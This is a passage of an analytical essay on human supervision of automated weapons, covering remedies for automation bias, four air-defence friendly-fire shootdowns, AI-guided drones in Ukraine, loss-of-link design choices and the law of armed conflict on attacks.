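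*Planted errors* would make mistakes less rare. If trainers added 50 false proposals to the 1,000 in the illustrative example, the supervisor would catch 36 of the 60 errors, and 42% of her vetoes would be right instead of 11%. She would get regular practice and have less reason to feel foolish when she objects. Lyell and Coiera found that people made fewer of these errors with less consistent aids, which offers some indirect support for the idea. But the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, or the supervisor will learn to tell them apart. The software must also withdraw, before the weapon fires, any that she misses. In a real raid, planted errors would take attention away from defending the ship, so they are better suited to exercises and quiet watches.

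Research has supported shorter watches for longer than any other remedy. Mackworth found that people did better when they watched for shorter periods, took breaks or received feedback. The experiment with 4, 8 and 16 targets suggests that giving each person less to watch can help too. But both remedies need more trained people, and one reason armed forces want automation is to use fewer. Changing watches during combat has another drawback, since the new officer has to learn what has been happening.

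*Forced pauses* give a person time to think but no new information. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A pause is therefore more useful if the officer has to check the proposal during it, for example by comparing the track with a second radar or making a radio call. In the illustrative example, suppose such a check confirms all six real errors and clears nine in ten of the sound proposals that the supervisor doubted. She would then veto six wrong engagements and about five sound ones, so more than half of her vetoes would be right. A supervisor can make such a check before an attack on a truck, but a crew facing a fast missile has no time for it.

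Another remedy is to stop the machine from recommending an answer. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next Tomahawk prototype would find the missiles able to reach a target but would not rank them. Sarter and Schroeder likewise favour displays that present information over those that recommend an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. An officer reviewing a strike might see the images and the intelligence before learning how the software had classified the building. This would come closer to the independent human judgement Sharkey wants, but it would give up most of the time that the recommendation saves.

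### From students to crews

Laboratory tasks differ from combat, and the real problem could be either better or worse than experiments suggest. Researchers need errors to study, so they usually make the machine wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in a weapon. In the Tomahawk experiment, the computer recommended the wrong missile to half of the students. A crew might see one error in several hundred engagements, or none in a whole career, so it would have more reason to trust its system than any student did.

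Crews also know much more than the Tomahawk students, who had trained for an hour and a half, or the cadets, who worked alone and had a few seconds to judge each unfamiliar silhouette. An experienced officer may recognise that a track is behaving oddly without being able to say why, and someone else in the room may have heard the aircraft on the radio.

Danger doesn't necessarily make people more attentive. Olson's review explains that people under heavy workload or time pressure concentrate on a few prominent signs and ignore the rest. In 1972, an airliner crashed in Florida after its professional crew, whose own lives were at stake, became so preoccupied with a burned-out landing gear indicator light that nobody noticed the aircraft slowly descending.

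The students in these experiments did not risk death by vetoing a sound engagement, so they were probably more willing to object than a warship's officer would be. In a strike on a distant building, a wrong decision endangers people elsewhere, and the officer's main personal risk may be a superior's complaint that she is working too slowly.

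## What the record of air defence shows

Armed forces have used supervised automatic fire for longer in air defence than in any other kind of fighting. Inquiries have reconstructed what real crews did when they believed they were under attack. Experiments cannot provide this evidence because they cannot make volunteers believe that a missile is about to sink their ship. Official investigators have examined four shootdowns in particular detail.

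### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. The ship's crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The Vincennes had the Aegis system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

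Much of what the crew believed was wrong, as was much of what Washington announced. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first statements of Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry. The last row of the table comes from Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, which compares the crew's reports with the recorded data.

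| | First reports | What the inquiry or the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 miles per hour | 400 to 475 miles per hour |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside it |
| Transponder | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14s | The same non-military code throughout |

The transponder is part of the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system and automatically answers radio queries from a ship or battery. People in the Vincennes's combat centre reported the wrong answer, although the recordings contained the correct one. The crew of another American ship, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired.

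The investigation into the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 found that the crew had been under severe stress, and it faulted one officer for passing information to the captain without checking it properly (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The Secretary of Defense approved the findings but directed the regional commander to withdraw an administrative censure (U.S. Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988).

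Crowe said that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and that he never got it. Even when every shot needs approval, a captain who fears for the ship can treat doubt about an aircraft's intent as a reason to shoot.

### Patriot and the British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot has to find its targets much lower down, where many more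 things can be mistaken for a missile. The Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, but came to trust the mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, as it returned to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when it picked up the descending aircraft. On their screen, the battery's crew saw the Tornado identified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer. The track met every condition for an attack, so they launched an interceptor in self-defence and killed both airmen.

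The British board of inquiry found a long chain of causes:

- The computer's target profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad, because its authors had based it on many missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. There is no firm evidence that it answered a query at any point in the mission.
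- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic.
- The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

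By this account a person launched the missile, so the engagement was closer to an approved shot than to a veto that came too late. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew could radio the next battery in a minute and probably couldn't in ten seconds. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A pause might therefore have saved the aircraft even if nobody on the crew had suspected a mistake.

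The American inquiry blamed fewer parts of the system around the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If so, those rules permitted the engagement that killed two allies.

### Patriot and the American F/A-18

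Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human check. Patriot units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April 2003, that check caused the next accident. Hawley gives the sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
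2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted to prepare to fire, not to fire.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the track at once.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the reported position. There was no missile there, but there was a US Navy F/A-18, and it hit that instead.

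The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to his carrier. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Formally, a person still had to act before the batteries could fire, but the director took that step without realising it was the decision to shoot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor, arguing that he had enough evidence after launch to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a harsher official finding, that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary didn't say which ones.

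### The Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, it fired at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe that night using the Navy's 152-page investigation. Times are in GMT.

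| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches strikes on the Houthis in Yemen |
| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets, goes down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defence |
| Shortly before the shots | The Gettysburg reduces its radar coverage so that its helicopter can land; its crew believes all friendly aircraft are back |
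| 23:25 | The ship fires at the first jet, which it has identified as an anti-ship cruise missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| By 23:26 | The ship has fired at a second jet |
| Almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain still hasn't ordered a ceasefire |

The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

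The ship's IFF had been failing for weeks, and the people on watch didn't know it was down that night. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account of the report in which the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up when you think a superior is wrong.

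The investigators still held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given everything he could have known, and that his team couldn't help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. According to Breaking Defense (2025), they also criticised over-reliance on information from the ship's technology. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The admiral who signed off on the report wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

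Command by negation failed here, as did approval. The investigators noted that the battle watch captain didn't "negate" the engagement or order anyone to hold fire for almost five minutes. The two shots came about a minute apart, so an immediate order might have prevented the second. The War Zone adds that people on the ship either didn't hear calls to cease fire or ignored them. How long the Navy took to halt the firing depended much more on how people communicated than on how fast anyone could press a button.

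### The defences that worked

The same systems have also saved many lives. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended in 2003. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews also held fire when that was the right decision. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson as saying they did not fire at six other missiles because of where those would land.

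The Houthis tried to attack Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times after October 2023, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation reported by Marine Corps Times. A Navy officer told The War Zone that more than 30 American surface ships had taken part in the fighting. On the night of the accident, American ships and aircraft had already shot down several drones and an anti-ship cruise missile, according to a Central Command statement reported by Fortune (2024). Houthi fire has sometimes left sailors "just seconds" to decide, according to Fortune. Vice Admiral Cooper gave the most precise official figure, 9 to 15 seconds for a ballistic missile.

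Some weapons may have missed or fallen short without anyone firing at them, so attempted attacks can't all be counted as correct engagements. The successes also don't show which form of control produced them. Cooper was describing a captain who decides whether to shoot, so the figure supports requiring approval as much as it supports automatic fire. Even if a captain correctly agrees with the computer within ten seconds, that doesn't show that ten seconds is long enough to decide the computer is wrong.

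### Why the record doesn't give an error rate

Hawley calculates that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units in 2003, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But this rate depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had correctly engaged 98 missiles instead of nine, with the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2%. With so few engagements, chance could also have changed the rate a lot.

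The rate is far lower when counted by flights, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. The Defense Science Board adds that the 60 or so Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The 18% is useful for judging what a Patriot that has just fired was firing at, while the per-sortie figure is more useful for judging a pilot's risk on a flight.

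Neither measures how good the supervisors were. For that, one would need to know how many mistakes they caught:

**share of errors stopped = errors vetoed / (errors vetoed + errors that got through)**

The inquiries establish that two errors got through in 2003, but not how many others the crews vetoed, and that number could be almost anything.

| Errors vetoed (hypothetical) | Errors that got through | Share stopped |
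|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 2 | 90% |

Successful vetoes are seldom recorded, because nothing is destroyed and no senior officer has to explain what happened. The correct judgement aboard the Sides is on record mainly because the crew of the Vincennes misjudged the same aircraft. Hawley heard stories of near misses in automatic mode during the 1991 war, but these were anecdotes that cannot be turned into a count.

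A full account would also include the engagements that supervisors wrongly stopped. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force banned Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because crews facing a ballistic missile often have no time to get permission. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it also had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the ban was never tested against one. If a missile had arrived while a crew was waiting for permission, the ban might now be seen as a serious mistake.

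These inquiries can therefore show how supervision fails, but not how often. A navy or army could better estimate how often it fails by logging every proposed engagement and every veto, then checking what each target actually was.

### Empty roles or unprepared crews

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars who have studied air defence systems, conclude that automation has left the systems' operators with reduced and often nominal roles. Hawley puts more weight on expertise. He considers a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, whatever authority the crew formally has.

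The F/A-18 case closely fits Bode and Watts's conclusion. The system's logic gave the tactical director few points where he could influence an engagement, and he misunderstood the one he used. Hawley also supports their conclusion. American policy had long required "positive human control" of these systems without clearly defining it, and he writes that officials could consider little more than "a warm body" at the controls enough to meet the requirement.

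The Tornado case is harder to assign to either side. The crew did little more than confirm what the computer had told them, so their role looks nominal. But if the British board is right that they had a minute and that waiting would probably have changed the computer's classification, the system's design left them a real role. The Army had taught them not to use it. The board called them "fully trained", so the fault was in what the training covered. The Army similarly said in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the officers' skills in following other air traffic.

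Bode and Watts's argument explains much less about the Vincennes. Rogers had real authority and minutes rather than seconds to decide. The recorded data were correct, but he made the wrong decision because people gave him wrong information during a battle, not because a computer had the power to fire. Automation might even have helped, since a rule that checked the recorded height would have found the aircraft climbing. An automated system might still have fired, though, because fighters climb too. Hawley still lists the Vincennes among the accidents that should have warned Patriot's developers about human performance in complex systems. That seems fair, because the captain depended on a team and its equipment to tell him what was outside.

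Faulty equipment and poor human judgement both contributed to the Gettysburg incident. The captain's role was more than nominal, since he decided to fire. But broken identification equipment made a friendly jet look like a missile, and neither he nor his team found the mistake. If they had practised more with the carrier's aircraft, someone might have asked whether every jet had landed. This supports Hawley, provided that "training" includes the whole group learning to work together as well as each operator learning to read a screen.

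By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training would mean for people who supervise automated air defence systems, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise them reliably. He describes these supervisors as stuck between manual control and automation good enough to need no help. He still supports automatic fire against large missile attacks, because people who insist on being involved in each shot could be overwhelmed.

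The Army's attempts to improve Patriot did not settle the argument. It changed the software, added training based on the 2003 accidents, and experimented with a larger command team in place of two people in a van. Hawley reports that when the Army tested these changes in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent. Bode and Watts could take this as evidence that the job itself is unworkable, but the test didn't show what well-trained crews could do, because Hawley also reports that the test crews had completed their training sessions without reaching the required standard. He adds that the Army moves people on before they become truly proficient. If only exceptional crews can supervise a weapon properly, and an army doesn't keep crews together long enough to become exceptional, then both explanations are right about the weapon as that army uses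 it.

### From the sky to a street

Hawley's history of Patriot shows the risk of moving a weapon's automation into a more crowded place. The automatic mode suited Safeguard, whose targets were at the edge of space, but it caused trouble when the Army used it in Patriot at altitudes where aircraft fly. Using such automation in a town would be a much bigger step in the same direction.

Part of the problem is that real targets can be rare. The Defense Science Board estimates that there were about 4,000 friendly flights over Iraq for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, a system that mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will fire at roughly as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Fighters may be just as rare among the civilians on a busy city street, and the software would have to be at least as accurate with much less information. The crews got these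 four cases wrong even though aircraft have transponders, flight plans and assigned corridors. A family in a van has none of these, and no radio to tell its attackers to stop.

Mistakes in air defence also leave unusually good evidence. An air force knows when one of its jets is missing, and radar recordings can show what a ship fired at. But after a strike on a vehicle, an army may never learn who was inside, or may count everyone killed as a fighter. A long record of apparently successful ground attacks would therefore be less reassuring than a similar record of air defence at sea.

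Air defence's failures are more likely to carry over to ground attack than its successes. A crew attacking a truck could also misunderstand which mode its weapon is in, trust a target profile that is too broad, or assume that someone else has checked for friendly forces. Patriot's nine intercepts show almost nothing about whether software can tell a soldier from a farmer. Crews attacking ground targets can wait more often than air defence crews can, but they may not do so. Patriot crews had learned to engage early even when waiting would probably have helped, and an army that judges its officers by the number of targets they hit may teach them the same habit.

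## What control remains when communications fail or conditions change

In all four shootdowns, people still had a working connection to their launchers, but drone crews in Ukraine often lose contact with their drones. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. An operator who can't reach a drone can't veto its attack or shut it down, so any remaining control has to come from what people decided before the link failed.

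Armies can try to keep the link between drone and operator. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. It also uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. A cable can preserve the operator's veto almost until impact, but its length limits the drone's range. Even when radio works, its signal can reveal the operator's location. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Commanders therefore have reasons to want a drone that needs no link, even when nobody is jamming it.

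### Terminal guidance

In terminal guidance, which soldiers also call last-mile autonomy, an operator finds a target on the drone's video and designates it. Software then steers the drone to the target and stays locked on even if jamming cuts the link. If the link is cut, the operator can no longer intervene in the seconds before impact. Under the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is only semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target.

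Both sides use terminal guidance routinely. In September, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI guidance*, 2026). It gave no starting number, so the total number of these strikes is unclear. The ministry also said its forces used more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets.

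The same announcement described a test of seven companies' drones. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts, and six of the seven did. This standard doesn't require much reliability, because a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. The ministry's description doesn't mention jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. The test is therefore evidence that the software can follow a vehicle, but it doesn't show whether the software can avoid hitting the wrong one.

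At 25 metres per second, a drone needs 20 seconds to cover those 500 metres. If the link fails at the start, nobody can call off the attack when a cyclist catches up with the vehicle.

The ministry says that a human still decides to carry out a strike. Censor.NET's report of the same announcement, *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, says the human decides only to use the AI. The difference may just come from translation, but it would matter in a rule, because a person who sends a drone to find its own target also decides to use the AI.

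### Drones sent to find a target

Some drones can search for a kind of target in a place people have chosen, without an operator designating a specific target. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, who told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away. AI would then direct the drones onto any military targets they found. It is unclear from his description whether an operator would confirm each target.

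At 150 kilometres per hour, a drone takes more than an hour to fly 100 miles. If the drone had no communications link, the decision to attack would rest on information more than an hour old, compared with 20 seconds in the terminal guidance example.

A drone that resists jamming may navigate without help and still require an operator to select and approve its target (Outlook India, 2026). The Cipher Brief's analysis of Ukraine found that full autonomy was still rare and that armies mostly used autonomy for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and avoiding collisions. Two reported attacks appear to have used autonomy for more than these tasks.

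### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. One hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, cites Ukrainian commanders and experts who said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. Hindustan Times reports that people were sheltering by that building,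 an apartment block.

Some of the physical evidence comes from other drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the small computers inside were its own. Investigators also found that the Russian drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas don't prove that software chose the target, because a drone could follow a preprogrammed route without one.

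The code is better evidence, but the account of it depends on the word of officials, who say that the computer was unencrypted and that they could read which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the fatal drone. According to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Russian authorities haven't publicly acknowledged the incident.

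Accounts also differ about where the drone landed. On the day of the attack, the head of the regional administration said it had struck the station's grounds and damaged cars there, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. According to the later investigation, it missed the station and hit a wall. If the first account were right, the software might have steered the drone roughly where its operators wanted.

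### A field near Bakhmut

The evidence for a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June report of the test, which apparently took place around mid-2024. Ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without anyone approving the final choice. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the drones killed at least two combatants.

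The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and may benefit if buyers believe it. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it. Drones that operate without a link may leave no operator logs or video, so it would be hard to establish whether they attacked only soldiers.

Kokhanovskyy said of drone attacks on a selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, the main limit on the drones was the choice of field. Soldiers could have protected civilians by watching the field beforehand and keeping the attack short, but these steps would not have protected an enemy soldier who tried to surrender after the link was gone, unless the software recognised surrender. This is the SIPRI and ICRC study's objection to relying on preset limits when weapons are used against people.

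The Russian drones reportedly had no means of contacting an operator, and the Ukrainian drones reportedly cut the link themselves, so jamming didn't remove the operator in either case. The people who sent the drones gave up both monitoring and command by negation at launch. A superior could have forbidden the launch, but afterwards only the limits and the order could restrain the drones.

### What narrower limits would have changed

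The Zaporizhzhia attack is a useful test of preset limits because the drone killed people without reaching any intended target. The limits in this table are hypothetical, and the last column assumes that the later account of the crash is right.

| Limit | A stricter version | Likely effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Attack only one type of propane tank | None, because the drone hit a wall on the way |
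| Area | No targets within 200 metres of homes | Rules out this petrol station |
| Duration | Permission expires after 15 minutes | Probably none if the flight was short |
| Number of engagements | One drone instead of about six | Fewer chances of a crash, but the one drone could still hit the wall |
| Abort | The warhead stays unarmed until the tanks are in view and the path is clear | Might prevent the explosion, if the software detects the building |

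Most discussion of autonomous weapons is about what they select, and the earlier formula for mistaken engagements also leaves out misses. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, the software selects the wrong object twice, and 10 of the other 98 crash into something on the way. Perfect recognition would prevent only two of the 12 failures. To reduce the harm from the other 10, the army would have to improve how the drones fly or keep them away from places where a crash would kill people.

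The deaths are weak evidence that autonomous selection is more dangerous than the alternatives. A pilot with a working link might have steered round the building or turned away, but pilots also crash, and a drone following fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". By Kramer's account, they also selected the station, and that choice probably affected who died more than the software's choice of tanks did. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, tighter limits would not have helped unless the people setting them had wanted to spare civilians, and requiring the same people to approve the final attack might not have helped either.

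### What a weapon should do when it loses contact

Designers can make a weapon *return* when it loses contact. It then attacks nobody, but an enemy can stop any attack by jamming the link. The weapon also needs enough range to fly home, so a drone that can fly 40 kilometres can attack targets only 20 kilometres away. One-way attack drones cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief, and equipment for returning and landing safely would raise that price.

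A weapon can also *neutralise itself*, by disarming its warhead or blowing itself up somewhere safe. This doesn't use up range, but jamming still defeats the attack, and a disarmed drone can still hit something when it falls. The enemy may also recover its computer intact. Ukrainian investigators learned about the Russian system partly from drones that hadn't exploded.

American policy, as Deveraux reads it, requires one of these two responses. A less restrictive rule lets the weapon *continue only against the designated target*, as terminal guidance does. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times and costs from $150. Some Ukrainian interceptors divide the work similarly against Russian attack drones. In Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the defence minister at the time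 said that the operator selects the target and orders the strike, and the system then guides itself.

This rule should specify what happens when the weapon loses its lock on a target. Suppose a designated truck drives behind a barn and two similar trucks come out the other side. If the software attacks whichever looks more like the one it lost, it has selected a target itself. A strict version of the rule would make the weapon break off the attack, though some targets would then be missed and drivers could escape by passing behind buildings. The rule should also limit how old a designation can be. A driver whom an operator saw alone 20 seconds ago is probably still alone, but after 20 minutes the driver might have picked up passengers.

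The rule also prevents attacks on any target that no operator can see. An army that wants to hit supply trucks 100 miles behind the front would have to relay the video to an operator or give up attacks that an area-launched drone could make.

### When the scene changes

Software that recognises a target well in training may do worse when the surroundings change. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A simulation may leave out the smoke, snow or tarpaulins that the drone encounters later. Kramer explains that AI systems find patterns in large amounts of data, which helps them handle unforeseen situations but also means that nobody can fully predict what they will do.

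Decoys can make a system that performed well in tests unreliable. Suppose software recognises 90% of real missile launchers and mistakes 30% of decoys for real ones. If the enemy sets out nine decoys for each launcher, only a quarter of the objects the software identifies as launchers will be real. An army might respond by sending four times as many drones, which would also cause more crashes and more explosions wherever the enemy had put its decoys.

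A designer can make the drone hold fire when fog lowers its confidence, though it will then fail to attack some real targets. But fog may hide a person standing beside a truck while the truck remains easy to recognise. The software would then identify the truck correctly and still kill someone it hadn't detected.

The Ukrainian officials' account of the Russian code mentions kinds of object the drone would attack, but none that would make it break off an attack. Designers could add some, for example by making a drone that targets vehicles hold fire if it detects people on foot nearby, but an enemy could exploit this by posting a soldier beside each truck. The same rule would not work for a drone that targets soldiers, which would need to distinguish them from civilians and recognise when they surrender.

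Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that weapons should have AI because AI can check a target before the weapon strikes, which an ordinary shell or unguided bomb can't do. That is a good argument if an army would otherwise shell the same place, but a weaker one if a drone lets the army attack a distant road it would otherwise leave alone.

Commanders also need to learn from mistakes, and a drone that destroys itself without sending back video leaves them little evidence. They could send a second drone to film the attack, but it would need a working link or enough range to get home.

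## Whether the law requires a human judgement for each attack

If investigators are right that the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, nobody could have called them back. Yet the law of armed conflict includes a duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this and related duties require a person to judge each attack as it happens, or whether a commander's judgement before launch can be enough.

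### Three duties

The main written source of this law is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precautions* require constant care to spare civilians. According to *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, this care applies to both planning and carrying out an operation, and must increase with the risk to civilians.

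Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, not on what happened. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the example of an attacker who expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack complies with the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive.

Under the precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. For example, a force needn't send a surveillance drone to check a target if the drone would be more useful elsewhere.

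The sentence about cancelling doesn't say who must cancel the attack, or to whom the problem must become apparent. It clearly covers a crew watching live video. Software that recognises a bus and breaks off can stop an attack without any human judgement. But if the software misses the bus and nobody is watching, nothing has become apparent to anyone. This might give an army a reason not to look, though the duties of verification and constant care make that hard to defend. Schmitt and Thurnher say it would clearly be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon where civilian aircraft might be present if the sensors that could recognise them were switched off.

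By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). They include Britain, Russia and Ukraine, but not the United States, Israel or Iran. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, also binds states outside the treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher regard all three duties as custom, and the ICRC notes that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in civil wars too. The dispute over autonomous weapons is mostly about what the duties demand, not whether they apply, though lawyers disagree about some details, such as whether custom requires an army to presume that a normally civilian building is civilian when in doubt.

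### What counts as one attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A warship that fires at an approaching jet is therefore making an attack in the legal sense. The speed of the threat limits what the crew can feasibly check, but doesn't remove their duties.

The definition doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins. If each engagement is a separate attack, each needs its own assessment, which a person may have to make. A commander might make a single assessment before launch if everything a weapon does inside its envelope counts as one attack.

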